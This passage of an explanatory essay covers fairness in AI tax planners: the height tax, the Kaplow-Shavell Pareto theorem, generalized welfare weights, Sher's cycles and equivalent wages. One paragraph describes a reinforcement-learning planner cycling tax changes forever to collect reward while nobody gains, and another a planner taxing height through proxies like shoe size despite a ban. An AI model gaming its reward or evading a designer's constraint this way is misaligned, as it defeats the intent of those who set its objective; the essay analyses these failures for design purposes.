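The calculation doesn't depend on why tall people earn more. Any fixed trait that predicts earnings could be used instead of height, and Mankiw and Weinzierl suggest that genes could one day be the ideal one. An AI planner might combine school records, family background and medical data to predict ability far better than height does.

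A planner that predicts people's earning ability very well and maximizes total utility may leave more skilled people worse off than less skilled ones. Suppose one person can earn 10 coins per unit of labour and another can earn 20, and each has utility ln C − L²/2, where C is spending and L is labour. If the planner knows both wages, it gives each person 15.8 coins to spend, but has the less skilled person do 0.63 units of labour and the more skilled person 1.26. The more skilled person ends up worse off only because their higher wage leads the planner to assign them twice as much labour.

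Many people would object that a height tax treats equals unequally. The economist Louis Kaplow has asked why society should give up gains for its average member to protect equal treatment within arbitrarily drawn groups. His question is fair, because "people with the same income" is only one way to define equals. Mankiw and Weinzierl insist that anyone who rejects the height tax must also reject or amend the utilitarian objective that leads to it, but they leave readers to choose a side.

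### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Adding fairness to the planner's score can lead the planner to rank a policy above one that everybody prefers. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that this will sometimes happen with any score that depends on something besides people's utilities and doesn't jump when the amount of some good changes slightly.

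Suppose a planner adds up two people's utilities and subtracts 5 if the tax depends on height. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Find two policies that leave everyone equally well off but have different scores. Such a pair must exist, or the score would depend only on utilities. Here both policies give each person 20, but only one of them uses height. The scores are 40 and 35.
2. Take the policy with the lower score and give both people a little more money, which raises each utility to 21.
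3. Check that the score is still lower. It is now 37, which is less than 40. If it weren't, a smaller gift would work, because the score cannot jump.
4. Compare the improved policy with the one that ignores height. Both people prefer the improved policy, 21 to 20, but the planner chooses the other.

Making the penalty smaller doesn't avoid the problem, since a smaller gift then produces the same conflict.

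The height tax provides a real but tiny example. Mankiw and Weinzierl also found a height tax that leaves nobody worse off than the best tax without height. It costs the middle group about $4 a year on average and pays the other two groups less than $3 each. Nobody loses, because the planner also adjusts tax rates within each group. A planner barred from using height would reject this improvement. Mankiw and Weinzierl suspect that most people would be comfortable with a larger version of it but object to sacrificing the tall for the short. If they are right, a ban on using height would rule out more than the public objects to.

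One way to satisfy both sides is for the planner to rank policies by total utility and use fairness only to break exact ties. This score is discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply, but exact ties are so rare that fairness would hardly ever affect the choice.

In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) questioned whether it holds in general without transitivity and independence, two assumptions they considered strong. Independence can be understood here as requiring that the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which others are available. A hypothetical rule shows why these assumptions matter: the planner first discards every policy that everyone likes less than some other available policy, then picks the fairest of those left.

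| Policy | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| Q | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| R | 30 | 15 | 2 |

If only Q and R are available, the planner picks Q, which is fairer. If P is also available, the planner discards Q, because both people prefer P, and then picks R over P. This rule gives weight to fairness and never chooses a policy when everyone prefers another available one. But its choice between Q and R depends on whether P is available. If the planner compared the policies two at a time, it would choose Q over R, R over P and P over Q, which is a cycle.

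In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell called the comment irrelevant to their article's main argument. They said the comment concedes that a society using a non-welfarist principle may face the conflict they described.

For an AI planner, the answer depends on whether fairness is part of the reward function or is applied after optimization. A reward function scores each policy independently of the others, so the resulting ranking is transitive and doesn't depend on which policies are available, and the theorem applies in full to any continuous fairness term. The two-step rule is still possible if the planner treats each person or group as a separate objective and returns a Pareto set, from which someone then chooses the fairest policy. This is a reason to merge objectives after optimization that is separate from uncertainty about their weights.

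A designer could also accept that fairness sometimes conflicts with making everyone better off. If a grossly unfair tax would make everyone very slightly better off, it is not obvious that the planner should choose it. Welfarists would object that if people feel worse off because a tax is unfair, their utilities should already reflect this, and if they don't feel worse off, rejecting the tax helps nobody.

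### Putting fairness into the weights

Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, tried to include fairness without giving up the Pareto principle. The designer chooses a positive weight for each person's next coin based on whatever seems morally relevant, rather than deriving the weights from a welfare function. The designer then judges a small tax reform by adding up the weighted gains and losses. A reform that makes everybody better off always passes, because every weight is positive.

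For example, a worker and an heir each have 40 coins to spend. A reform would take 1 coin from the heir and, after administrative costs, give 0.8 to the worker.

| Weights | Worker | Heir | Weighted effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on spending alone | 1 | 1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Lower for unearned income | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |

A planner that looks only at spending rejects the reform, but one that gives less weight to income that comes from luck accepts it. Weights could also depend on how much tax a person already pays, whether they are below a poverty line, or how well they have done compared with others from a similar background. A designer who dislikes the height tax could give tall people a very large weight whenever they pay more than short people with the same income, so that the tax would pass only if tall people gained from it too.

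The weights fit into the Saez formula, which the AI Economist's designers used for comparison. Using them changes the value judgement but not the economics of how people respond to taxes. In their 2014 slides, Saez and Stantcheva point out that policy makers usually consider reforms to the existing system rather than maximize a stated objective.

### Going round in circles

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, showed that policy comparisons based on these weights often contradict each other. The example below simplifies one of Sher's, in which a person's weight rises with the tax they pay. Saez and Stantcheva suggested such weights to represent a libertarian view.

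A and B have identical skills and tastes and differ only in a label that the tax can depend on. Earning 100 coins takes effort that each values at 50 coins, and earning 40 takes effort that each values at 8. Each chooses to earn 100 if their marginal tax rate is zero and 40 if it is 60%. The planner also gives or charges each a fixed sum, so it can control how much tax they pay in total. "Net" means earnings minus tax and the value of the effort.

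| Policy | A earns | A's tax | A's net | B earns | B's tax | B's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 31 | 40 | 3 | 29 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 31 | 100 | 21 | 29 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

Each policy raises 22 coins. Under policy 1, A pays far more tax than B, so A has the larger weight, and moving a coin from B to A is an improvement that gives policy 2. Policy 3 swaps the two marginal rates and adjusts the fixed sums so that neither person gains or loses, so the planner is indifferent between 2 and 3. B now pays far more tax and has the larger weight, so moving a coin from A to B is an improvement and gives policy 4. Swapping the rates back restores policy 1, again with no gain or loss. The planner therefore prefers 2 to 1 and 4 to 3, and is indifferent between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 1.

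Reinforcement learning could turn this inconsistency into a practical failure. Suppose the planner's reward for each policy change is the sum of people's gains and losses, each weighted by the tax that person pays. Going from policy 1 to 2 earns 17 points, going from 3 to 4 earns 19, and the swaps earn nothing. The planner can repeat this cycle of tax changes forever and earn 36 points each time, although nobody is better off at the end of a cycle.

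Sher also proved exactly when such cycles occur in his model, in which extra money doesn't change how much people want to work. The weights avoid cycles only if a person's weight stays the same whenever their utility stays the same. Weights that meet this condition can be derived from a welfare function that adds up transformed utilities. The transformation can depend on a person's fixed traits, so a designer could give less weight to people who were born rich. But a weight that depends on tax paid or on current spending, such as one that drops at a poverty line, leads to cycles.

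Sher argues that judgements based on the weights have to be consistent with each other, even if the weights are only meant to judge small reforms to today's system, because a government will adopt a reform that looks good and then consider the next one. Consistency matters even more for an AI planner, which may compare thousands of tax systems before it recommends one.

In a 2021 draft, Sher concluded that designers who want broader values should reconsider the Pareto principle. He sketched a planner that weighs libertarian rights against people's preferences. The planner ranks policies consistently but sometimes rejects what everyone wants, much as Kaplow and Shavell would predict. Later papers that cite Sher include *Fair Earnings Tax Reforms* (2023) by Erwin Ooghe, Erik Schokkaert and Hannes Serruys, and *Taxing Identity* (2026) by Joel Slemrod.

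### A fairer measure of who is badly off

Marc Fleurbaey, who proposed equivalent income, and François Maniquet instead use fairness to decide how to measure each person's situation, then rank policies by those measurements. In *Fair income tax*, they want the ranking to favour some transfers from better-off to worse-off people. They also want no redistribution if everyone has the same skills, since incomes then differ only because people chose to work more or less.

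One measure that fits these aims is the "equivalent wage", the hourly wage that, with no taxes or benefits, would leave a person as satisfied as they are now. Suppose there are no taxes yet and three people work as follows.

| | Hourly wage | Hours | Income | Equivalent wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| Eli | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Finn | 5 | 40 | 200 | 5 |

Eli and Finn have the same income, so an income-based measure such as the Gini index treats them alike. Only Finn is badly off when measured by equivalent wage, because Eli could earn as much as Dora but prefers the free time. A planner that raises the lowest equivalent wage would help Finn.

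Scoring policies by equivalent wages satisfies the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers one policy to another, everyone's equivalent wage is higher under it, and so is the planner's score. For any given group of people, the score depends only on how satisfied they are, so the Kaplow-Shavell theorem does not count against this method. Fairness affects how the planner compares one person's satisfaction with another's.

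Fleurbaey and Maniquet derive a simple test for income taxes. Under this test, the better of two tax systems is the one with the lower maximum average tax rate within the range of low incomes. In the invented example below, £15,000 is the most that someone on the lowest wage can earn.

| Income | System 1: tax | Average rate | System 2: tax | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | −£6,000 | −120% | −£1,000 | −20% |
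| £10,000 | −£2,000 | −20% | −£2,000 | −20% |
| £15,000 | £1,500 | 10% | −£3,000 | −20% |

The highest rate is 10% in system 1 and −20% in system 2, so system 2 does better on the test. If the lowest wage is £8 an hour, system 1 guarantees these workers an equivalent wage of £7.20, and system 2 guarantees £9.60. System 2 is much better for people who work full time on low pay, but it gives £5,000 less to someone who earns £5,000.

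That may be fair if the person has chosen short hours, but it seems harsh if illness or childcare prevents them from working more. An AI planner that uses the test needs a reliable way to tell these cases apart, or it will treat people who can't work more as if they preferred leisure.

Fairness-based measures have other drawbacks. They ignore how much happiness people get from money, so a planner who uses them may pass up a large gain in total utility. They also violate one of Arrow's conditions, because the ranking of two tax systems depends on how people would feel about wages that neither system offers. As with equivalent income, the planner needs a lot of data about people's tastes, and the designer has to choose the measure. In their 2018 survey, *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet say that fairness principles generally require choosing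 carefully how to represent utility.

The equivalent wage also wouldn't rule out a height tax. The planner would tax tall people if that helped raise the lowest equivalent wages. The measure distinguishes low pay from short hours, but it doesn't limit which traits a government may use to set taxes.

### What to maximize and what to forbid

A designer can put some fairness aims into the objective and enforce others by limiting which policies the planner may choose.

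| Fairness aim | Where to put it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Extra help for people with a poor start in life | Objective | Weights that depend on fixed background traits |
| Compensation for low pay but not for chosen short hours | Objective | Equivalent wages |
| Protection from very high taxes | Constraint | A cap on each person's tax |
| No tax on height | Constraint | A list of traits that taxes may depend on |
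| Equal tax on equal incomes over ten years | Constraint | A tax on ten-year average income |

The aims in the first two rows concern how well off people are and why, which a consistent score can represent. Those in the last three rows concern what a government may do to people. A designer could turn these into penalties, but the planner would then violate them whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. Suppose the penalty for basing taxes on height equals 0.3% of national income. In Mankiw and Weinzierl's main calculation, the height tax is worth 0.19%, so the planner does not introduce it. If people respond much more strongly to taxes, the height tax is worth 0.49%, and the planner introduces it, whereas a ban would still rule it out.

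A ban is also simple to model. Sher treats any trait that a tax must not depend on as one the government cannot see, so the planner maximizes the same objective over a smaller set of taxes. Unlike the limit on the average budget deficit discussed earlier, a ban creates no problem for a single reward function, because it restricts the tax rules themselves and not average results.

An AI planner with no data on height could still tax it indirectly if it has data on other traits. It could tax shoe size, or combine dozens of harmless-looking facts that together predict height. A list of permitted traits is safer than a list of forbidden ones, and the restriction should cover everything the tax bill depends on.

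A ban on basing taxes on traits such as height will sometimes make the planner reject a policy everyone prefers. The designer could allow an exception when nobody would be worse off than under the best tax that obeys the ban. The exception would be worth a few dollars a year for height. It could be worth much more for a trait that predicted earnings almost perfectly, because the planner could replace taxes that discourage work with fixed charges.

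Somebody also has to decide which traits belong on the list. Tax systems already account for disability, marriage and the number of children. One possible distinction is that a disability or a child changes how much money a person needs, while height mostly predicts how much they can earn. Utilitarians would reply that both are reasons to move money to people who will benefit more from it, and that the distinction therefore has no moral importance.
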